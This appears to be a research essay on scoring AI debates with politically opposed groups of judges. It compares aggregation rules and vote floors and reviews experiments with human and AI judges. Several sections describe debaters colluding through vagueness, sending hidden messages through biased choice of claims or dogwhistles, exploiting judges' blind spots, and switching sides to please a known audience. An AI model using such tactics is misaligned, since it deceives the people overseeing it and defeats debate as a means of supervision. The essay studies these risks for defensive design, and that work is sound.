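Laprevotte's alternative keeps the model's estimates of raters but drops the intercept. It publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence behind five notes that X has already published. The comparison uses four measures, each taken separately for raters on the two sides of zero:

- the total weight of support;
- the total weight of opposition;
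- the number of ratings;
- the number of raters far from the centre.

The new note must match or beat each of the five earlier notes on all eight numbers. It fails if any note that X rated unhelpful has evidence at least as strong on all eight. It must also still qualify after one imaginary opposing rating of maximum weight is added. If the earlier decisions and the estimates of raters are held fixed, an extra supporting rating can never disqualify a note.

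Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published 105,019 notes, including about three-quarters of the 91,670 that X published. For notes published by both, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people whom X had selected at random. They rated the 35,945 notes that only the rule would have published helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 92.0% for notes published by both.

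These are good results for a rule that publishes so many more notes, but about a third of the notes it added would no longer have qualified once all their ratings were in. Adding the rule to X's system would also make it harder for coordinated raters to suppress notes but easier for them to promote bad ones. Lowering the threshold in X's second model is simpler and did about as well. The notes that only the lower threshold added scored 2.1 points higher than those that only the precedent rule added.

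In a debate, the rule would be most useful for keeping the evidence from the Left and the Right separate, so that extra enthusiasm on the Left can't make up for weaker support on the Right than a precedent had. But a new debate programme has no precedents, and old ones would carry over any mistakes the earlier judges made. The rule also gives only a yes or no, so a debater that fails doesn't learn whether it came close.

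### What debaters would learn

Some of the problems on X come from letting people choose what to rate. A debate designer can have every judge on a panel vote, which would produce data similar to the dense data that led to few errors in Truong and colleagues' simulation. If panels are the same size, the volume effect shrinks all the scores alike and leaves the ranking unchanged. If panels differ in size, the designer should scale the penalty to the size of each panel, because otherwise the same argument will score higher with a larger panel.

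X's threshold is less useful for debates. Baxter and colleagues explain that when raters who usually disagree can't agree on any note, no note appears. That suits a social network, but a debater in training needs a score every time. In the running example, all three arguments would fail X's test and earn the same reward of zero. Using the height at zero as a continuous score makes more sense. If every judge sides with one debater or the other, the two debaters' heights add up to 100%, and the debater above 50% wins.

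This score on its own doesn't discourage slant. With the groups at −1 and +1, a gain on the Left still offsets an equal loss on the Right. A fixed limit on slant would matter only when the debater was close to it, and a debater trained with one would probably learn to stay just inside. The designer could instead charge for slant gradually:

score = height at zero − c × size of the slope

This score is the equal-weight average when c = 0 and the minimum rule when c = 1, because subtracting half the gap between the groups' rates from their average leaves the lower rate. At c = 0.5, the one-sided argument scores 35%, the even argument 59% and the strong but uneven one 60%. The even argument scores highest once c passes about 0.56.

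Even with a penalty for slant, the score rewards any appeal that the axis doesn't capture. If a confident tone wins five points in both groups, the intercept rises by five points and the slope doesn't change. Good evidence and clear reasoning can have this effect, but so can jokes, flattery, a longer answer or a falsehood that both groups already believe. The score would also miss a division among judges that cuts across the axis, as would any score that omits that division.

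Baxter and colleagues are fairly optimistic on this point. In their experience, a note that people who usually disagree both find helpful tends to be accurate, and even polarized raters can agree that a video is two years old. But Community Notes are short and cite sources that raters can open. Debates over immigration or abortion depend less often on a fact that anyone can look up, and a judge who reads only the transcript can't check the facts that do come up. The opposing debater may expose a false claim, but has less reason to challenge one if both camps would resent the correction. To find out how serious this problem is, a designer could occasionally include arguments with known errors that appeal to both camps, and see how high their intercepts are.

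## When the rules pick different winners

The rules so far have scored one debater's arguments without comparing them to the opponent's. If every judge must back one of the two debaters, the opponent's support rate in each group is one minus the debater's. With two groups, this link removes most of the differences between the aggregation rules.

### Two debaters and two groups

Under the minimum rule, the opponent does worst in the group where the debater does best, so its score is one minus the debater's higher rate. The debater's lead is then:

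lower rate − (1 − higher rate) = a(Left) + a(Right) − 1

Under the product rule, the opponent scores (1 − a(Left)) × (1 − a(Right)), which multiplies out to 1 − a(Left) − a(Right) + a(Left) × a(Right). When we subtract this from the debater's product, the two copies of a(Left) × a(Right) cancel, and the lead is again a(Left) + a(Right) − 1. The equal-weight average gives the same lead.

| Debater's score, opponent's score | Minimum | Product | Average | Debater's lead |
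|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 15%, 5% | 0.14, 0.04 | 55%, 45% | 10 points |
| Even argument | 58%, 38% | 0.36, 0.16 | 60%, 40% | 20 points |
| Strong but uneven argument | 50%, 10% | 0.45, 0.05 | 70%, 30% | 40 points |

The minimum rule ranks the even argument first and the one-sided argument last by a wide margin, but a designer who chooses it for that ranking can lose the ranking when scores are turned into rewards. If the higher score wins the debate, all three arguments win. If the reward is the size of the lead, the strong but uneven argument gets the largest reward, and a point gained on the Left makes up for a point lost on the Right.

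All rules that treat the two groups alike and give a higher score when support rises in both pick the same winner. If a(Left) + a(Right) is more than 1, the debater's rate on the Left is higher than the opponent's rate on the Right, and the debater's rate on the Right is higher than the opponent's rate on the Left. Swapping the opponent's two rates doesn't change the opponent's score, so the debater scores higher.

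Scoring by group can still produce a different winner from a pooled vote. A debater that wins 70% of the Left and 25% of the Right wins the pooled vote with 52%, but it loses under all three group rules because its two rates add up to only 95%.

### When the winners differ

The rules can pick different winners if judges rate each debater separately or can abstain, because the two debaters' rates then needn't add up to 100%. Suppose judges say whether each debater was convincing and can say yes to both. If one debater makes the strong but uneven argument and the other makes the even one, the first wins under the product rule and the second under the minimum rule.

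The rules can also disagree when there are three or more groups, even if every judge must choose a side. Suppose we add a group of centrists:

| Debater's support (Left, Centre, Right) | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 35% | Debater wins, 51.7% to 48.3% | Debater wins, 0.126 to 0.104 | Opponent wins, 40% to 35% |
| 75%, 75%, 5% | Debater wins, 51.7% to 48.3% | Opponent wins, 0.059 to 0.028 | Opponent wins, 25% to 5% |

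Under the minimum rule, a debater wins only if its highest and lowest rates add up to more than 100%. The middle group has no effect, so in the first row the opponent wins despite losing two of the three groups. The product rule uses all three groups but gives extra weight to a near-total rejection. In the second row, the 5% on the Right outweighs three-to-one majorities in both other groups.

The designer can also make the rules matter by rewarding each debater for its own score, whoever wins. The minimum rule then favours the even argument again, but this reward changes how the debaters behave towards each other.

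### Why both debaters may want to narrow the gap

The original debate game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is always the other's loss. That is no longer true when each debater earns its own minimum score. With two groups, the two scores add up to:

lower rate + (1 − higher rate) = 1 − gap between the groups

After the one-sided argument, the gap between the groups is 80 points, so the two debaters' scores add up to only 20 points. If the debaters could bring both groups to 55%, they would score 55% and 45%. Each would gain 40 points, even though the debater's average support would not change.

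They could do this honestly. Suppose 80% of the Left and 30% of the Right back a proposal to admit more workers. These numbers are partly due to the Left overlooking the proposal's costs and the Right wrongly thinking it would end border checks. If the opponent explains the costs and the debater corrects the Right's mistake, support might move to 70% and 45%. The debater's score then rises from 30% to 45%, and the opponent's from 20% to 30%.

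*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) deliberately gives debaters shared incentives by rewarding each one for how much its message reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. Debaters add points the others missed, look for flaws in their own claims, and support those claims with quotations that software checks against the source. This is meant to prevent faults of competitive debate such as false evidence and overconfident claims.

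That reward depends on a correct answer, whereas the sum of two minimum scores depends only on how closely the groups agree. Debaters can raise that sum just as well by being vague. If one says that immigration should be "fair and well managed" and the other replies that it should be "sensible and controlled", judges have little to disagree about. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that debaters without zero-sum rewards have an incentive to collaborate, possibly in ways that reduce accuracy. They could do this without exchanging secret messages, because over thousands of debates each could learn that its score falls when the discussion gets specific.

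Rewarding debaters for their own minimum scores also weakens the incentive to point out an opponent's mistakes. Suppose a debater has 62% on the Left and 58% on the Right, and a rebuttal would add 10 points on the Left. The opponent's minimum would fall from 38% to 28%, but the debater's would stay at 58%. If the rebuttal also lowered the debater's score on the Right by even one point, the debater would be better off leaving it out.

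The product rule also creates an incentive to narrow the gap, but a weaker one. Closing the strong but uneven argument's 40-point gap without changing its average would add 20 points to each debater's minimum score, but only 0.04 to each debater's product. Under the equal-weight average, the two debaters' scores always add up to 100%, so they cannot both gain.

A designer could compromise by subtracting part of the opponent's score:

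reward = own minimum − w × opponent's minimum

At w = 0, each debater earns its own score, and at w = 1, it earns its lead. The even argument stays ahead of the strong but uneven one until w reaches about 0.29, but at that weight the debaters still keep about 71% of their possible joint gain from narrowing the gap. With two groups and forced choices, the designer must therefore give up either most of the protection against collusion or the minimum rule's preference for even support. Rewarding the lead seems safer when the debate is mainly meant to expose errors.

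### Debates that neither side wins

If the designer scores belief change and every judge must choose a side both before and after the debate, one debater's gain in a group equals the other's loss in that group.

| | Change for the debater (Left, Right) | Debater's smallest change | Opponent's smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | +35, −15 | −15 | −35 |
| Even argument | +2, +28 | +2 | −28 |
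| Strong but uneven argument | +30, +20 | +20 | −30 |

Whenever the groups move in opposite directions, both scores are negative, because each debater has lost support in one of the groups. If the higher score still wins, the one-sided argument wins by 20 points, and the debater learns that driving the groups apart can win. Multiplying the changes doesn't help, because the opponent's changes have the opposite signs, which cancel in the product, so both debaters always get the same score.

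A designer could instead declare no winner when the groups move in opposite directions. This removes the reward for the one-sided argument but gives a losing debater a way to avoid defeat. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and no winner 0. If a debater's opponent has gained 20 points on the Left and two on the Right, the debater needs to win back only a little more than two points on the Right to raise its score from −1 to 0. It can do that with a crude appeal to Right loyalties, because losing more of the Left won't lower its score.

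Scoring such debates as a loss for both sides would remove this benefit. But both debaters would then gain from keeping the groups from moving apart, which would give them another reason to be vague. A score between 0 and −1 would reduce both problems without solving either.

The designer also needs to ignore small movements. If a debate has no effect, noise alone will make the groups appear to move in opposite directions about half the time. Requiring each group to move at least five points would prevent many of these false alarms. Even then, some good arguments will go unrewarded, because accurate information about who gains and loses from a policy can legitimately push groups apart.

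### Floors in every group

A floor is the minimum support a debater must get from each group to win. With a floor of 25%, the one-sided argument fails because it has only 15% on the Right, and the opponent also fails, with 5% on the Left.

With two groups and forced choices, a 25% floor can never make the trailing debater the winner. The leader's rates add up to more than 100%, so if one is below 25%, the other must be above 75%. The opponent then has less than 25% in that second group and misses the floor too. With three groups, the opponent can pass when the leader fails. In the earlier example, the leader has 75%, 75% and 5% and misses the floor, but the opponent has 25%, 25% and 95%, so it passes and could win.

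With a 25% floor in each group, a debater can no longer win a majority vote with only 51 Left judges. It needs at least ten of the 40 Right judges, and could win with those ten and 41 from the Left. Beyond those ten, a Right vote helps it no more than a Left vote. Below ten, a debater rewarded only for winning gets nothing for going from six Right votes to eight, which makes the floor hard to learn from.

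### Evidence from presidential elections

Some countries with deep ethnic or regional divisions require presidential candidates to meet vote floors across regions. *The Centripetal Spatial Vote Distribution Requirement in Presidential Elections* (Trzciński, 2017) describes the rules in Nigeria and Indonesia. Since 1979, a Nigerian candidate has needed the most votes nationally and at least 25% of the votes in at least two-thirds of the states. In Indonesia, a candidate wins in the first round with more than half of the national vote and at least 20% in more than half of the provinces.

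The Nigerian rule blocks candidates whose support is concentrated in too few states. If all the states cast equal numbers of votes, a candidate with 90% in a third of them and 10% in the rest would have about 37% nationally. That would win many three-way races, but the candidate would miss the floor in too many states. Because the rule requires the floor in only two-thirds of the states, no single state has a veto, but a candidate can still ignore the remaining third. If a debate had three groups of judges and the same rule, a debater could ignore one group completely.

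The political scientist Donald Horowitz, in *Conciliatory Institutions and Constitutional Processes in Post-Conflict States*, argues for such rules with an example that has the same 60/40 split as the panel of judges. If everyone votes for their own ethnic group's party, the smaller group will be in opposition forever. Horowitz wants politicians to depend on some votes from other groups, so that they have to show they are willing to compromise. He argues that Nigeria's rule, together with the division of its large regions into smaller states, produced "presidents with panethnic outlooks" and made it hard for purely ethnic parties to compete. He also cites a study of India that found less anti-Muslim violence in states where the ruling party needed some Muslim votes.

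The evidence for the floor itself is weaker. According to Trzciński, no such rule in any country had kept a front-runner from the presidency up to 2017. That could mean the rule does nothing, or that candidates broaden their appeal in advance because of it. Trzciński favours the second explanation, but finds no convincing evidence that the rule reduces ethnic conflict. Nigeria and Indonesia have other institutions with the same purpose, and the fairness of many Nigerian elections before 2015 is doubtful. Kenya has a similar rule, but conflict there has increased.

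Suberu (2022), in *Ethnic inequality, the federal character principle*, notes that fierce disputes still followed the Nigerian presidential elections of 1979, 1993 and 2011. Horowitz acknowledges that Nigeria applied its conciliatory rule to only one office, while most legislators could still win with their own group's votes. He also reports the political scientist Arend Lijphart's objection that a majority can use a few minority votes to gain power without giving the minority a share in government. Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman dispute whether a related system, in which voters rank the candidates, encourages moderation.

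Lijphart's objection also applies to debate. If about 13 of the 40 Right judges hold liberal views, as estimated earlier, their votes alone would put a debater on the liberal side above a 25% floor on the Right. In *Electoral Systems and Their Goals*, Horowitz (2003) similarly expects the election rules to encourage conciliation only if territory is a good proxy for ethnicity. Most Nigerian states contain either part of a large ethnic group or several smaller ones, so 25% in a state doesn't necessarily show support from any particular group.

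A designer also has to decide what happens when nobody meets the floor. In that case, Nigeria holds a run-off between the candidate with the most votes and the one who won the most states, according to *Electing Presidents in Presidential and Semi-Presidential Democracies* by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that advises on elections. The floor still applies in the run-off, but not in the third round that follows if neither candidate meets it. Indonesia and Kenya drop the floor in the second round. International IDEA points out that dropping the floor weakens the rule, because a candidate with a national majority is unlikely to lose a later round. A country needs a president, but AI training can continue without a winner in every debate, so a designer never has to drop the floor.

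The wording of a floor matters too. The Nigerian constitution, reproduced in International IDEA's *Electoral system for the president*, requires 25% of the vote in "two-thirds of all the States in the Federation and the Federal Capital Territory". The newspaper Peoples Gazette reported that in the 2023 election, Bola Tinubu reached 25% in more than two-thirds of the states but got less than 20% in the capital territory. Mike Igini, a former electoral official, argued that a candidate needed 25% in the capital as well. The electoral commission declared Tinubu the winner, and the Supreme Court upheld the result.

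That election also shows how low turnout can weaken a floor. According to the United States Institute of Peace, officials counted only 24.9 million votes from 93.4 million registered voters. Since the floor is a share of votes cast, 25% in a state can represent a very small part of its population. In a debate where judges can abstain, the designer should measure support as a share of all the judges in a group.

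### Words that each group hears differently

A debater can also win support from both groups by using words that each group understands differently. Suppose it calls for "an immigration system that meets the country's needs". Left judges take this to mean more work visas, and Right judges take it to mean stricter enforcement.

| | Left | Right | Minimum | Debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague proposal | 85% | 80% | 80% | 65 points |
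| Clear proposal for more visas | 85% | 25% | 25% | 10 points |
| Clear proposal for stricter enforcement | 30% | 80% | 30% | 10 points |

The minimum rule, the product rule and the intercept all give the vague proposal an excellent score because they use the judges' verdicts but not their reasons. They would also give a high score to an appeal to a prejudice that both groups share.

An opponent can try to expose the ambiguity by asking what the proposal would do. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a similar problem from their experiments, in which people debated questions, many of them about physics. A dishonest debater would make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was most useful. Their solution is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can question this copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued, and quote its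 answers to the judge. The debater then has to commit to one meaning early or risk contradicting itself.

This should work fairly well on the immigration proposal if the opponent asks whether the number of visas would rise. But the debater could answer every time that the number should "reflect the country's needs". The judges would have to penalize that answer as evasive, because it would be consistent but uninformative.

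Whether the opponent has an incentive to ask depends on the reward. If the debater admits that it favors more visas, its support on the Right falls to 25%. The opponent then has 15% on the Left and 75% on the Right, so it gains nothing if the designer rewards its minimum score, which remains at 15%. If the designer rewards the lead instead, the opponent gains 55 points by exposing the ambiguity. This is another reason to prefer zero-sum rewards when judges must choose a side.

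Coded language is harder to expose. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) discusses dogwhistles, expressions that carry one message for an in-group and another for everyone else. One example is "inner city", which some listeners understand as a reference to Black people and others take literally. Unlike an openly partisan cue, a dogwhistle may go unnoticed in the other group. A debater trained on the minimum could therefore use one to gain support in the group where its score was lowest. If the opponent explained the hidden meaning, the debater could deny it, and the judges might think the opponent was being unfair.

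The opponent also has to recognize the code. According to *IYKYK* (2025), earlier research found that language models explained dogwhistles better when the prompt included cues such as a definition of the term. This suggests that designers should tell debaters to look for dogwhistles. New dogwhistles are harder to recognize, and people keep changing their codes to avoid notice. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) found only two studies of dogwhistle detection in English, both with only small tests on new dogwhistles. But today's models are much more capable, and an opponent trained alongside the debater may have learned the same codes.

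Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can argue for the correct verdict while conveying a further message through its choice of claims, without using coded words. In their model, the debater reports a series of probabilities, and the opponent can challenge any that are too inaccurate. The debater can push every report slightly in the same direction without reducing its chance of winning, and the information this conveys grows with the number of rounds. In an immigration debate, a debater could do something similar by choosing true examples in which the offender was always an immigrant.

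Checking each claim separately wouldn't reveal this pattern, so Holland and colleagues also have the opponent look for a consistent bias across several rounds. In their model, this limits the strategy but gives the judge more work. They don't claim that it stops every hidden message.

A designer can also look for such messages without relying on the opponent. After the debate, judges could write down what they think the debater's proposal would do, and the designer could compare the two groups' answers. This should reveal simple ambiguity, but judges may not notice or admit that they responded to a coded phrase. To detect coded phrases, the designer could have another model rewrite the debater's case in plain, literal language and show it to a fresh panel. If support fell sharply in one group but not the other, that group was probably responding to the original wording and not just the stated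 argument.

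## What AI debate experiments with opposed judges have found

Two research teams have shown AI debates to people who began on opposite sides of a belief and reported the results for each side. Both teams used questions with a known answer and measured accuracy, the share of judges who chose that answer. When one debater argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, accuracy is also the first debater's support rate. We can therefore apply the scoring rules to real groups of judges, although neither team did so.

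### COVID-19 claims and two groups of judges

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 fact-checked claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They answered before and after three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions.

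In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly picked answer, which was wrong about half the time. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Accuracy before → after | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | Equal-weight average | Less accurate group |
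|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 63.1% → 70.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Single adviser | 63.4% → 56.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 61.4% → 60.2% | 59.3% → 56.0% |

With the single adviser, accuracy fell by 7.4 points among mainstream judges and rose by 5.0 among sceptical judges. These changes partly cancelled out, so average accuracy fell by only about one point. If we score each method by the change in accuracy in the group where it did worse, debate gets +6.9 and the adviser gets −7.4.

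Debate's advantage is much clearer for the mainstream judges, who finished 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with the adviser. Sceptical judges finished 4.7 points more accurate, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Both figures compare final accuracy, although the paper's abstract presents them as improvements. Judges in the adviser sessions started slightly less accurate, so debate's advantage is smaller when measured by how much judges improved, at about 14 points for mainstream judges and 2 for sceptics.

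### Why accuracy is not agreement

After the debates, the two groups were almost equally accurate, but they may still have disagreed about many claims. Given their accuracy, a randomly chosen mainstream judge and a randomly chosen sceptical judge could agree about a claim anywhere from 40% to 98% of the time. Agreement would be highest if both groups tended to be wrong about the same claims, lowest if they were wrong about different ones, and 58% if their mistakes were unrelated. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether debate brought the groups closer together.

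We also can't tell from these results how any single debate would score under the minimum rule, because each group had only about two sessions per claim. Each judge also asked their own questions, so no two judges read quite the same transcript.

Groups can also agree on something false. Rahman and colleagues break down the adviser sessions by whether the adviser was right and whether the judge already agreed with it, which is enough to calculate the adviser's support rates. The table compares these with the debaters' rates.

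| Support before → after | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser arguing for the right answer | 63% → 86% | 61% → 82% |
| Adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 36% → 71% | 42% → 53% |
| Debater arguing for the right answer | 64% → 71% | 62% → 69% |
| Debater arguing for the wrong answer | 36% → 29% | 38% → 31% |

An adviser with the wrong answer won a majority in both groups. The minimum rule would give it 53% on final agreement and +11 points on belief change, so a designer who looked only at its scores would think it had brought the groups together. The rule would reward this adviser, though one with the right answer would score higher on both measures.

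The debater arguing for the wrong answer lost support in both groups when an opponent was present. On these claims, adding an opponent protected judges more than requiring support from both groups would have. Mainstream judges needed that protection more, since they sided with a wrong adviser 71% of the time, compared with 53% for sceptics. This may be because people who trust official sources are also more willing to trust an adviser who cites studies.

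These results come from experiments with GPT-4o, an old model by current standards, on factual claims with published evidence behind them. A more persuasive debater might do better when arguing for the wrong answer. On a question of values, researchers could measure only support rates, not accuracy.

### Judges who began with a correct or a wrong belief

Carro and colleagues (2026) used ten less familiar subjects, all scientific or technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They sorted participants by a general belief, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then tested them on a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Using separate questions for sorting and testing avoids much of the regression to the mean described earlier.

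Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the specific question in three turns of up to 100 words each, with no information about the judges' beliefs. The researchers analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments, and each person judged only once.

In the main experiment, 92 people read a debate on their own, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

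The gain from debate is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The people who read a debate happened to start with accuracy below 50%, ten points lower than those who questioned an adviser, so some improvement was likely anyway. In two other experiments, participants read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points before the discussion began. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 people who read a debate rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

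In the combined figures, accuracy rose from 65% to 70% among the 181 people with the correct general belief and from 28% to 44% among the 143 with the wrong one, so the gap between the groups shrank from 37 points to 26. Even so, fewer than half of the people with the wrong belief sided with the debater who had the right answer. That debater's lead, calculated as in the previous section, is 70 + 44 − 100 = 14 points, whether the verdicts are combined by the average, the minimum or the product rule.

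### Panels of three

Carro and colleagues also tested whether panels do better than individuals. After the fact, they grouped 216 of these participants into 72 panels of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. Majority voting raised the panels' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people. But the two methods' final results differ by only two panels out of 72, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the weighting helped.

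The makeup of the panel mattered far more. In half of the panels, most members had begun with the correct general belief, and in the rest most had begun with the wrong one. After the debate, weighted voting gave the right answer in 86% of the panels whose majority began correct and 44% of the others. This 42-point gap is wider than the 26-point gap between individuals because voting within a panel exaggerates the majority's view.

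Discussing a debate didn't make people more accurate at judging it. In one experiment, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% when people discussed the debate with two AI models, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### AI personas as stand-ins for groups

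Training a debater takes thousands of verdicts, so a designer may want to replace each group of people with AI models told to think like its members. This works only if the models respond to arguments as those people would.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. These personas judged debates correctly 77.3% of the time when the debaters knew nothing about them, and 78.5% when the debaters knew their details. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. The researchers see personas as a promising way to supervise AI systems, and they may be, if the aim is to find the right answer. But a stand-in for a group should make the same mistakes as the group, and these personas were right more often than the people they represented.

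The personas also predicted individual verdicts poorly. In debates they agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did with no persona (67.9%). For sceptical judges, adding the persona lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%. Given how accurate the people and the personas were, they would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their mistakes had been unrelated. Two people from the same group might not agree much more often than that, so a fair test would also need to measure how well one person's verdict predicts another's.

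Personas did raise agreement with human judges in the adviser sessions, from 52.2% to 64.7%. Perhaps a debate gives the judge so much material that the persona matters less.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar test by telling AI judges to hold either the correct or the wrong general belief. The table compares three of these models with the 324 people. "Lead" means how far ahead the debater with the right answer was.

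| Accuracy before → after the debate | Correct general belief | Wrong general belief | Gap between groups | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% → 70% | 28% → 44% | 37 → 26 points | −7 → +14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 78 → 85 points | +5 → +2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 70 → 94 points | +3 → +5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 93 → 80 points | +1 → +20 points |

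Debate brought the two groups of people closer together, but it pushed the two groups of Claude judges further apart, and it widened the gap between the two GPT-5.2 groups even more. After reading the same debates, Claude and GPT-5.2 judges with the wrong belief became even less likely to choose the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash behaved more like the human participants, in that both of their groups improved.

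The AI judges also followed their assigned beliefs too closely. Before the debate, people's general belief matched their answer to the specific question about two-thirds of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Sonnet 4. For example, a person who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist may still have heard of Concorde. The instructions may partly explain the difference, since they told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could reasonably prioritize either.

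A debater trained on these panels would learn different things depending on which model played the judges. With GPT-5.2, 6% of the wrong-belief group would side with the right answer, so even an excellent argument would score close to zero under the minimum rule. Before training on AI judges, a designer should show the same debates to some real members of each group and check that their verdicts shift in the same direction as the model's.

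Some AI judges had trouble with debates even when nobody assigned them a belief. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, though it rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beats consultancy on code, logic and mathematics when the judge is above a certain level of ability. That would explain Gemma's result. It is less convincing for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance.

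### Debaters who know their audience

The debaters in the 2026 experiments knew nothing about the judges' beliefs, unlike those in the 2025 study described at the start, which often switched to the side that suited the judge. To establish what each model thought beforehand in that study, Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions and kept the 145 that all four models answered consistently even after rewording.

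Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often when they advised the judge alone, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they debated with an opponent. All four were instructed to convince the judge, so switching was a sensible way to do that. A debater trained to win verdicts would have the same goal.

This is good evidence that debaters adapt to an audience they know about, but it doesn't show that adapting helps them win, because the AI judge was told to be objective and never played the character the debaters read about. With this judge, models won more often when they defended the answer they had originally favoured. Switching sides may therefore make a debater less persuasive, and whether it helps them win will depend on how strong the judge's views are.

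Rahman and colleagues' experiment partly tests whether debaters with assigned sides gain an advantage by tailoring their arguments to the judges. The judge personas were about as accurate when the debaters knew who they were as when they didn't. But both debaters had the same information about the judges, so any advantage from tailoring may have cancelled out.

### The argument for diverse juries

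As Carro and colleagues summarize it, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that a dishonest debater could win by learning to exploit judges' systematic errors, and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. A trick that works on one judge should fail on others with different weaknesses, so it would win too few votes to decide the debate.

Suppose, for example, that each judge has a blind spot for 10% of false claims and always believes a debater who makes one of them. If three judges share the same blind spots, the debater can win a majority on 10% of false claims, just as it could with one judge. If their blind spots are independent, at least two judges will miss the same false claim only 2.8% of the time. With seven judges, a majority will miss only 0.3%.

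The benefit depends on the judges making different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges of right and wrong answers, gives a formula for this:

variance of the jury's error = (1/K) × ε × (1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]

Here K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging seven judges' verdicts reduces the variance to a seventh of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance only falls to 57%, and adding more judges can't bring it below half. In practice, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes.

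People share some weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards whichever side used rhetoric designed to exploit a bias, such as a preference for jargon or longer answers. The researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect in ordinary debates is probably smaller. There is little reason to expect a preference for jargon to depend on politics, so a panel split evenly between Left and Right could still share it.

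Carro and colleagues found that when every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three, as we would expect if copies share their mistakes. Diversity seemed to help when judges discussed the debate. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when they combined different models and personas, but the accuracy of seven-judge Claude panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

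The reason seems to be conformity. On the seven-judge Claude panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On the diverse panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Requiring everyone to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% on panels of three Claude judges.

But the experiment doesn't test most of what the argument depends on. The researchers didn't test voting by diverse panels, which is the most direct way to overrule one judge's errors. Their diverse panels varied both the model and the persona, so we can't tell which helped. Most importantly, the debaters argued fixed statements and weren't trained against these judges. A debater that can choose what to claim will search for the 2.8% of false claims that still fool a majority. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their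 results describe average debates and not the worst case, which is what worries Voudouris and colleagues.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), already listed several of these questions as open problems, including whether weighting ratings by confidence, pooling them, or letting people discuss before rating would produce better training signals. So far, results from human studies are encouraging for pooling, inconclusive for confidence weighting and disappointing for discussion.

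### Training or ranking debaters on a cross-group score

None of these experiments trained or ranked debaters using a score that combines the verdicts of opposed groups of judges. Carro and colleagues write that existing debate experiments use a single judge for each debate. Prasad and Nguyen's panel of six AI judges is an exception, but they only added up the judges' confidence. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trains debaters on the verdict of one AI judge. In its experiments, an extra turn for rebuttal made a weakened judge nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without that turn.

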